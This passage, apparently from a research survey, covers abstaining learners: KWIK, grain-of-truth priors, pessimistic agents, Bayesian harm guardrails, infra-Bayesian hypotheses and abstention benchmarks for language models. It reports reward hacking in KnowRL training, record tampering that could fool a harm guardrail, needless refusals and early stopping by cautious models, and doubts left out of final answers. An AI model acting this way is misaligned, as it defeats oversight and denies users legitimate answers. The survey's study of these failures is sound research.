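Learners for planted inputs see the label, so they detect the problem after one mistake, but their algorithms have no sensible response. The algorithm in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* begins each round by checking whether any remaining hypothesis predicts "yes", and it predicts "no" if none does. Once a captured tank has eliminated the last hypothesis, the algorithm would predict "no" for every picture for the rest of the run.

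Only the two rules that compare inputs could abstain before making a mistake. Both depend on a representation in which the marking stands out. They would also treat a snow-covered tank as unfamiliar, even though the tank-type hypothesis would classify it correctly.

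## Weaker substitutes for a correct hypothesis: grain of truth and incomplete hypotheses

The guarantees in the previous section depend on restricting the inputs. Other researchers accept arbitrary inputs and assume less about the hypotheses. Some let the learner's starting probabilities be wrong by a limited factor, and others let a hypothesis describe only part of the world.

### A grain of truth

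A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each function a probability before the learner sees any labels. Taylor's alternative to KWIK, as MIRI describes it, assumes that this prior, Q, is wrong. The target comes from an unknown "true" distribution P, and the learner should do almost as well, on average under P, as if it had known P. No learner can promise this if Q and P may differ in any way, so Taylor adds a condition called a grain of truth:

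Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every function f.

Let L(f) be the learner's total loss over a run when the target is f. If losses can't be negative, then

E_P[L] = Σ P(f)L(f) ≤ Σ kQ(f)L(f) = k × E_Q[L].

The expected loss under P is therefore at most k times the expected loss under Q, which the learner can in principle calculate. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe. With k = 1,000, a learner that must keep this probability below 1% under P has to keep it below 0.001% under Q. Over a million predictions, that is an average risk of one in 100 billion per prediction.

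A learner can satisfy the condition by averaging 1,000 candidate priors, without knowing which one is right. If one of them is P, the average gives every function at least 1/1,000 of its probability under P.

How much this relaxes realizability depends on P. Suppose P assigns all its probability to a single target, so Q must assign that target at least 1/k. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most k functions can have probability 1/k or more. The problem is then ordinary KWIK learning with a finite class, and the learner could run the enumeration algorithm on those functions and answer ⊥ at most k − 1 times.

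The condition adds more when P is spread over so many functions that Q gives each one almost no probability. A short list of candidates would then probably miss the target. The bound on expected loss still holds, but it doesn't rule out mistakes. Taylor hadn't finished this work at the time of the talk, but reported initial results suggesting that a learner could do well and avoid catastrophes in at least some cases, such as online supervised learning.

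### When the prior leaves out the truth

No value of k satisfies the condition if P gives positive probability to a function that has zero probability under Q. Suppose the tank classifier's prior gives half its probability to the tank type rule and half to the brightness rule. The correct rule, which makes an exception for captured tanks, then has probability zero. Once a label has ruled out brightness, the learner calculates an expected loss of zero but mislabels every captured tank.

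The failure can be partial. Let r be the probability, under P, of all the functions that violate the condition, and let M be the largest possible loss. Splitting the sum into two parts gives

E_P[L] ≤ k × E_Q[L] + rM.

If r is 5%, the learner can't guarantee a risk of catastrophe below 5%, however cautious it is under Q. This is more informative than the KWIK guarantee, which gives no limit on errors once the target is outside the class. But the designer would have to estimate r, the probability of concepts that nobody thought to include.

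A prior over computer programs leaves out much less. It can give every program a nonzero probability that halves with each extra bit of length. The drawback is that k becomes very large. If the shortest program for the target has 1,000 bits, k is about 10³⁰¹.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply a similar condition to a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. The environment never resets, so a single mistake can change everything that follows. The imitator keeps a probability for each model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. At each step, it does the following:

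1. It ranks the models by their current probability. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

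With two leading models, this could give:

| | Turn left | Turn right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the models disagreed and each predicted a single action with certainty, the imitator would always ask, as a KWIK learner would, but it would never ask if the models agreed exactly.

The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models and has a prior probability w above zero. The true policy then stays among the leading models for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% for w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000. While it does, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

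Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the imitator's probability of asking at each step is cubed and the cubes are added up, the expected total is finite, however long the run lasts. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit.

In their toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three fussy clients and chooses four features of a restaurant for each request, such as whether it has vegetarian options. The imitator has about 530,000 models of these choices. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the choices no longer match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of requests, and no client quit.

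The theorem is far too weak to predict this. If all the models start with equal probability, its upper bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example.

The guarantee about rare events is also weak. When the imitator asks with probability q, the demonstrator's possible response adds to the probability of each action, so an action can be up to 1 + q times as probable as it would be if the demonstrator always acted. These factors multiply over a run, so if the probabilities of asking add up to 10, a particular course of events can become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable.

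Cohen and colleagues' general theorem has to allow for much more asking than that. Suppose there are two actions and ten steps, with w = 1/10 and α = 1/100. Their limit on an event's probability then drops below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. They acknowledge that the dependence on w is a weakness and suggest having the demonstrator always act at first, so that the true policy's probability can rise.

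They call realizability infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid certain bad events if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely caused them, but they don't prove this.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent that pursues rewards needs a model of its environment as well as of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects its most probable world models until together they cover a fraction β of its total belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across these models is highest. It lets a mentor act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

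Their main safety theorem is that, with high probability, the agent won't cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers never described that event. The proof uses a copy of the true world model in which all rewards are zero forever once the event has happened. The two models make identical predictions until then, so no observation before the event can lower the probability of the copy relative to the original. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

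The theorem needs the true environment to be in the class, and the class must also contain the altered copy. If the true environment has prior probability w and the copy has c times as much, the chance of failure is at most

(1 − β)/(cw).

If c and w are both 1/1,000, keeping this below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999.

The same argument applies to harmless events, because it doesn't depend on the event being bad. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid a cure for a disease as carefully as an explosion, if neither had happened before. It could still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions that have each been taken many times, and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

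Cohen and Hutter say that a large enough class, such as all semicomputable world models, would make the realizability assumption "innocuous". (A semicomputable model is one whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below.) But they can't ensure that an agent could calculate its beliefs over such a class. This difficulty is behind Taylor's remark that hypotheses must fit in one's head. Cohen and Hutter offer their agent as an idealized design for tractable approximations to follow.

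### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same idea to check another system's actions. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member predicts. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the risk.

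Their guardrail gives this role to the leading theories, which it selects by the same rule as the imitator above. It blocks an action if any of them gives a probability of harm above a chosen threshold. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the true theory has prior probability w and generates the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its probability then never falls below δw, however much data arrives and in whatever order.
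2. If α is less than δw, the true theory is always among the leading theories. Its probability exceeds α, and the combined probability of the theories it has to be compared with is at most 1.
3. The highest estimate among the leading theories is therefore at least as high as the true theory's own estimate.

If w = 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, α must be below 1/100,000, so the guardrail has to account for some theories that are very probably false.

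For independent data from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule that uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. This rule is safe once enough data has arrived, but the theorem doesn't determine how much data that takes.

One experiment tested the guardrails on an agent that chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. The agent's theories included all 1,024 possible reward rules, so the problem was realizable. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

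The threshold also matters, because even a guardrail given the true rule allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 steps would die in about 93% of episodes.

### When no theory is cautious enough

Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. Using the most cautious theory doesn't remove this requirement. Suppose two medicines each carry a 0.1% risk of serious harm alone but are usually fatal together. If every theory adds the two risks, the highest estimate for the combination is about 0.2%, and the guardrail approves the prescription.

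They note that part of their result for independent data still holds when the true theory is not in the class. The learner's probability concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. This measure depends on how well a theory predicts typical data, so if very few patients in the data took both medicines, a theory that adds the risks could be the closest one available. The guardrail would then assign it more and more probability.

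A related problem arises when one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the system records it. They make the same predictions until the recording fails, so a cautious guardrail keeps both. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the data would wrongly favour the theory about recorded harm.

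This work has continued in the Scientist AI programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes this kind of system as a safer alternative to AI agents, cites the 2024 bound. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) describes the aim as training predictors that approximate Bayesian probabilities without having goals of their own. According to its summary, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This resembles KWIK's requirement that a learner either predict accurately or abstain. LawZero, which is developing the system, plans to use it as a guardrail that evaluates other AI systems' actions and blocks harmful ones. A guardrail that relied on the 2024 bound would depend on the same condition on the prior, and would also be subject to any errors in approximating the probabilities.

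Bengio and colleagues list partial theories among their open problems. A complete theory of the evidence will usually be too large to work with. If bounds could use partial explanations, the prior would no longer have to include one model that gets everything right.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of partial hypotheses called infra-Bayesianism. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes it as a framework for learning when none of the learner's hypotheses describes the real world.

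Suppose a source produces a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the learner to represent. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit, so any hypothesis simple enough for the learner is wrong about the odd ones. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes learning a property such as "every other bit is a 0" instead. The hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are 0. It does not constrain the odd bits, so their values cannot contradict it.

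In general, an incomplete hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis is true if the world always behaves according to some member, which may change at any time. Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. In the example, "every even bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0" are both true, and the first is more useful.

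Kosoy has called this setting quasi-realizable. For example, a machine might have a dial that runs from 0 to 1, with a reward that depends on the setting. If the reward is a polynomial of degree d, d + 1 tests determine it. If the reward can be any function, tests give no information about untested settings. In a quasi-realizable version, each hypothesis is that the reward never falls below a particular polynomial. The learner only has to earn as much as the best true hypothesis guarantees. It can repeatedly pick the lower bound with the highest peak among those that fit its tests so far, and try the setting where that peak occurs. If the reward is below the bound there, the test rules the bound out. Otherwise, the learner earns at least the peak value.

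### What an incomplete hypothesis guarantees to an agent

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) turn this idea into guarantees about rewards. Suppose an agent can buy from one of three suppliers each day. One hypothesis is that the first supplier's expected value is always at least 0.7, and another is that the second's is always at least 0.9. No hypothesis is about the third.

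The agent can start with the second supplier and switch to the first if the second's average reward falls clearly below 0.9. With this strategy, the agent's average reward approaches at least 0.9 if both hypotheses are true, and at least 0.7 if only the one about the first supplier is true. The third supplier may be worth 1.0, but the agent might never try it. The theory doesn't count this as a loss because it defines regret as the difference between what the agent earns and what the best true hypothesis guarantees, assuming the worst behaviour that the hypothesis allows.

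Kosoy proves regret bounds for classes whose hypotheses correspond to points in a Z-dimensional space. Over T rounds, the regret grows roughly like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy's bound is proportional to Z², and Appel and Kosoy reduce this factor to Z. Both bounds also depend on the geometry of the class, and are larger when a hypothesis meets the edge of the set of possible distributions at a shallow angle.

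Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Their bound on regret over T episodes is of order

H√(S³AT),

up to logarithmic factors, if the guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants, this is about 0.63 per episode after a million episodes and 0.063 after 100 million. The method isn't computationally efficient.

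They argue that realizability becomes "much weaker" in this framework. A household robot's hypothesis could give fixed probabilities for its own movements and the objects around it, and leave people's behaviour largely open. By contrast, they note, methods that allow an approximation error, like agnostic KWIK, usually need a model that is nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic models tend to be good in some regions and inaccurate in others. An incomplete hypothesis can describe the good regions and leave the rest open. But whatever it does specify must still be true, and the regret bound requires at least one true hypothesis in the class.

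To learn which hypotheses hold, their agent runs an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that wins money whenever the hypothesis is true and rules out the market's prediction. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same. A true hypothesis's bettor can't keep winning for long, because it would end up with more money than the market contains.

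A second kind of error requires an extra bettor. Suppose a supplier's real value is 0.8 and the true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7. A market that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it is too optimistic. A pessimistic bettor profits from this mistake and pushes the prediction down.

With 1,000 hypotheses, the market's total squared error relative to a true hypothesis is at most about 12.2, with 99% probability. Therefore, in a run of any length, the error averaged over the agent's choice of action is larger than 0.1 in at most about 1,220 rounds. Unlike a KWIK learner, the market makes a prediction in every round and doesn't indicate which predictions are bad.

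### Predicting a set of labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* studies a version without probabilities, in which hypotheses and predictions are sets of labels. For example, physics limits where a car can be a second from now but doesn't determine what the driver will do, so a hypothesis about the car allows every position the driver could reach.

The learner can make two kinds of mistake. It is overconfident if the observed label isn't in its predicted set, and underconfident if its set includes a label that the true hypothesis excludes. Predicting every label, the closest equivalent of ⊥, is therefore a mistake whenever the true hypothesis is more specific. The learner sees the label after every round, but it doesn't find out when it has been underconfident.

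For a finite class, a simple learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes in total, counting both kinds. It predicts the labels that all the remaining hypotheses allow, or any single label if there are none. It then removes every hypothesis that doesn't allow the observed label. Predicting only labels that every remaining hypothesis allows can't make the learner underconfident, and each wrong prediction removes at least one hypothesis.

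In the tank example, a designer could include four hypotheses. The table shows a run in which "either" means that both labels are possible.

| Picture | Tank type | Brightness | Tank type, but either label if captured | Either label for every picture | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, bright, captured by the US | Soviet | Soviet | Either | Either | Soviet | US |
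| US tank, bright | Ruled out | Ruled out | US | Either | US | US |
| US tank, dark, captured by the Soviets | Ruled out | Ruled out | Either | Either | Either | Soviet |

The learner makes one mistake and then answers "either" only for captured tanks. No sequence of labels can contradict the hypothesis in the fifth column. This class therefore always contains a true hypothesis, so the learner can never give more than three wrong answers. But if the designer had left out the hypothesis about captured tanks, the learner would have ended up answering "either" for every picture, which is correct but useless.

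Which of the three growth rates mentioned earlier applies over N rounds depends on the class:

| Growth of mistakes | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A quantity called the ambiguous Littlestone dimension is finite, and it then equals the worst-case number of mistakes | Any finite class |
| About √N | That dimension is infinite, but the ordinary Littlestone dimension is finite when each set of labels counts as one label | One unknown input always has label 1, and every other input can have either label |
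| N | Both dimensions are infinite | Every possible rule |

The example in the middle row shows where the square root comes from. The learner can predict "either" for an input until that input has appeared √N times with label 1 and never with label 0. It then predicts 1, and returns to "either" if a 0 appears. It is underconfident at most √N times, all on the one special input. It is overconfident at most once on each other input, and only after that input has appeared √N times. At most √N inputs can appear that often in N rounds, so over a million rounds the two kinds of error total at most 2,000. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000.

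The same three growth rates occur in "apple tasting", an older problem in which a learner sees the correct label only if it predicts 1. *Ambiguous Online Learning* proves that each apple-tasting problem has an ambiguous version with exactly the same worst-case number of mistakes. In both settings, the data don't reveal some of the learner's mistakes.

The paper assumes that some hypothesis allows every observed label, and leaves open the case where none does. Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods don't apply to that case. Adding a hypothesis that allows everything, as in the tank example, raises the limit for a finite class by at most one.

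### Whether these learners can be right or answer ⊥

None of these guarantees restores the KWIK promise, as a class with two incomplete hypotheses shows. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, and the other allows any sequence of bits. A learner that must never give a wrong answer can't predict 0 for an even bit, because the second hypothesis allows a 1. No number of zeros rules out that hypothesis, so the learner has to answer "either" for every even bit.

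In ordinary KWIK, one label would show which hypothesis is correct, but here a label can fit both. To use the pattern, a learner must eventually risk a mistake. If it predicts 0 until an even bit is 1, it makes at most one.

The learner would also have to see that mistake. If it received labels only after answering "either", as in KWIK, it would predict 0 for every even bit and never find out that some were 1.

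## Experiments with learners that say "I don't know"

The unanimity rule, under which a learner answers only when all the hypotheses that fit its data agree, has worked in at least one practical task. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applied it to semantic parsing, the task of translating a question into a formal database query.

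### Translating questions only when every mapping agrees

The learner assumes that each word contributes the same symbols to the query wherever it appears. Suppose it has seen the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". It can subtract the second from the first and add the third to get the query for "area of Ohio". This is noiseless linear regression again, with words as the inputs.

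Infinitely many mappings from words to symbols can fit the training data, but the learner needs to compare only two. It picks one from the interior of the set of mappings that fit, then a second at random from a small ball around the first. If any mappings in the set disagree about a new question, these two will disagree with probability 1.

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about US geography, with 600 questions for training and 280 for testing. The learner found the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and made no errors. The best ordinary parser of the time had precision and recall of 91.1%, though its designers had tailored it more to the task. On 280 questions, that parser would get about 255 right and 25 wrong, whereas the learner got about 165 right and none wrong, and left about 115 unanswered.

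The true mapping was not in the class. "Largest" means longest in "largest river" and biggest in "largest city", so the researchers used pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. They also merged two symbols and removed every training example that their fitted mapping couldn't reproduce exactly. They acknowledge that their assumptions were still wrong for real questions, so their theorem doesn't explain the perfect score. Removing the examples that didn't fit also removed the evidence that the class was wrong. If future questions come from the same source, 165 answers without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.8%.

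The method can also tolerate errors in the training labels if the designer knows an upper limit on their number. The learner then keeps every mapping that disagrees with the training data on at most that many symbols. On artificial data, where the true mapping was in the class, precision stayed at 100% as this number rose, but the learner answered fewer questions.

### Stacking blocks with and without a teacher

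Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, tested KWIK in a simulated world where an agent stacks blocks. The agent was given the possible effects of each action, but not their probabilities or the conditions the action required. To put a block down, for example, the agent had to be holding it and the destination had to be clear. A teacher demonstrated the task whenever the agent predicted a much lower reward than the teacher could earn.

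| Agent | Assumption where it lacks data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK | Actions lead to high reward | Never received a demonstration, and spent exponentially long testing possible conditions |
| Mistake-bound | Actions fail | Learned the conditions from one demonstration, but received more for several episodes while it learned the probabilities |
| Mixed | Actions fail if their conditions are in doubt, but unknown probabilities are worth exploring | Usually needed one demonstration, with two exceptions in 30 trials |

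The simulation's true rules were conjunctions of three or four conditions, so they were in the hypothesis class by design. The KWIK agent was slow because learning conjunctions without risking a mistake takes so long. Its optimism slowed it further, because an agent that always predicted a high reward never got help.

### When a neural network agrees with itself

A large neural network can have billions of adjustable weights, and nobody can list all the settings that fit its training data. So a designer who wants to use agreement as a signal has to compare a few separately trained networks, or several answers from one network.

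Two mappings were enough for Khani and colleagues because the second could vary in every direction that the data left undetermined, but networks trained by the same method may vary in only a few of these directions. If the method tends to learn brightness before tank type, ten networks trained on the original tank pictures could all label a bright US tank Soviet, and their agreement would reflect only that tendency.

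Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained language models to judge consistently which tasks they can do. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each task eight times. Its reward is the share of these judgments that match the majority. If six judgments are "feasible" and two are "infeasible", the reward is 0.75. A wrong judgment repeated eight times earns the full reward of 1, because the training never checks whether the model can do the task.

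The models learned to exploit this by writing tasks that were too simple or too complex to cause disagreement, and by using words that made the verdict obvious. Kale and Dhami responded by filtering out repetitive tasks, unnatural text and giveaway words such as "image" and "video".

After 30 rounds of training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights improved from 33.6% to 43.0% on a test of whether its judgments matched its own earlier classification of tasks. On 1,000 questions from SelfAware, an outside test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show separately how often the model answered wrongly or refused needlessly. The result is also modest, because a model that called every question unanswerable would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 66.7% for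 detecting unanswerable questions.

### Training a model on its own failures

A training method can instead compare a model's answers with correct ones. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers to each training question. If all five are wrong, the method trains the model to give the correct answer followed by an "I don't know" marker. It also gives more weight to questions that the model already answers well. The marker is meant to show when the model is likely to be wrong.

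The table shows results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The last column combines the model's accuracy with the share of its wrong answers that it marked.

| Questions | Right answers marked "I don't know" | Wrong answers left unmarked | All answers that were wrong and unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 11% | 44% | 31% |
| Medicine | 22% | 49% | 40% |
| Science | 4% | 78% | 29% |

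An older method, R-Tuning, left only about 10% of the wrong general-knowledge answers unmarked, but it also marked half of the right ones.

The marker did not carry over well to questions that have no answer. On SelfAware, the model marked 42% of its responses to answerable questions but only 16% of its responses to unanswerable ones. It had learned to recognize questions like those it had failed in training, and an unanswerable question might not resemble them. No one knows whether some setting of the model's weights would let it answer every medical question correctly, so researchers cannot check realizability here as they can in the blocks world.

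Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, let the designer choose how cautious the model should be. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" a value c between them, so attempting a problem pays only if the chance of success is above c. But when they trained a small model on this reward directly with c = 0.4, it learned to abstain on every problem. They therefore trained models to maximize

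(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The first term becomes extremely negative if the model stops solving problems, so it can't settle into abstaining on everything. But this also means the model should keep guessing. Suppose its attempts at a problem succeed with probability p < c, and it can't tell which attempts are correct. The expression is then highest when the model attempts the problem with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p), which makes its chance of a wrong answer 1 − c. This is 20% even at c = 0.8, the most cautious setting in the experiments.

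On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, a model with 4 billion weights gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems when told to be optimistic. When told to be careful, it gave wrong answers to only 8.9%, while its share of right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. Even then, it was right on at most 17.8% of the problems, so at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Questions with missing information

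Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether 20 language models abstain when a question has no definite answer, using questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't stated. For some mathematics problems, they deleted everything except the final question.

The models seldom abstained needlessly. When they should have abstained, how often they did varied by dataset, from almost never on one medical dataset to almost always on a set of known unknowns. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. These two often invented the missing facts, and they expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers.

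These models are now old, and training can improve the result. Arora and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, and its careful setting achieved an F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. They point out that the test classifies problems only as answerable or unanswerable. A model therefore loses points when it abstains because a problem is too hard for it, although a KWIK learner would be right to abstain.

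*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six newer models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with an image. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it was unclear which object the person meant. A KWIK learner has the opposite strength, since it outputs "I don't know" when several interpretations fit but can't detect that the right one is missing. More reasoning effort again made abstention rarer, this time in the GPT 5.4 family.

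### What the newest models gain by refusing

Some models from late 2026 abstain far more often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about satellite images, with "insufficient evidence" as a possible answer. On the 12 questions where that was the correct answer, ten models each gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5.

Many of the same models also gave this answer when the evidence was sufficient. The next table converts the published percentages into counts for 41 questions that required a map, with three runs each.

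| Model | Right | Wrong | Needless "insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35 | 6 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 27 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra made one error, compared with 25 for GPT-6 Sol, but it also gave 38 fewer right answers. Some of its abstentions came from stopping early. On questions that involved recognizing something in an image, the three most cautious models usually abstained after two or three steps without opening an image, but typically took five to ten steps when they answered. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time.

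### Removing the correct answer

An error rate measured on chosen questions can help predict errors on similar questions but, unlike a KWIK guarantee, it doesn't limit errors on questions an adversary picks. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small change to the questions can matter.

They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with four answers and an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so the only right response was to abstain. This is much as if a designer had left the correct hypothesis out of the class. The table gives results for six of the eight models. The wrong-answer figures in the second column are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

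| Model | Wrong, correct answer listed | Abstained, correct answer listed | Wrong, correct answer removed | Abstained, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 3% | 63% | 26% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 6% | 90% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 42% | 0.2% | 98% | 2% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 48% | 0% | 99% | 2% |

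Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant for two of them, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as needless when the correct answer is on the list. This is a harsh standard when the model could otherwise only guess. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some abstentions may be reasonable responses to faulty ones. About 92% of the answers ChatGPT Astra gave in the first version were right, which suggests that it abstained mostly when it was unsure.

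This caution only partly carried over to the second version. ChatGPT Astra answered about 34% of the questions correctly when the correct answer was among the options. Once that answer was gone, its abstentions rose by 11 percentage points and its wrong answers by 23. Someone who tested only the first version would have expected about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, but an adversary could have raised that to 26 by changing one option in each question.
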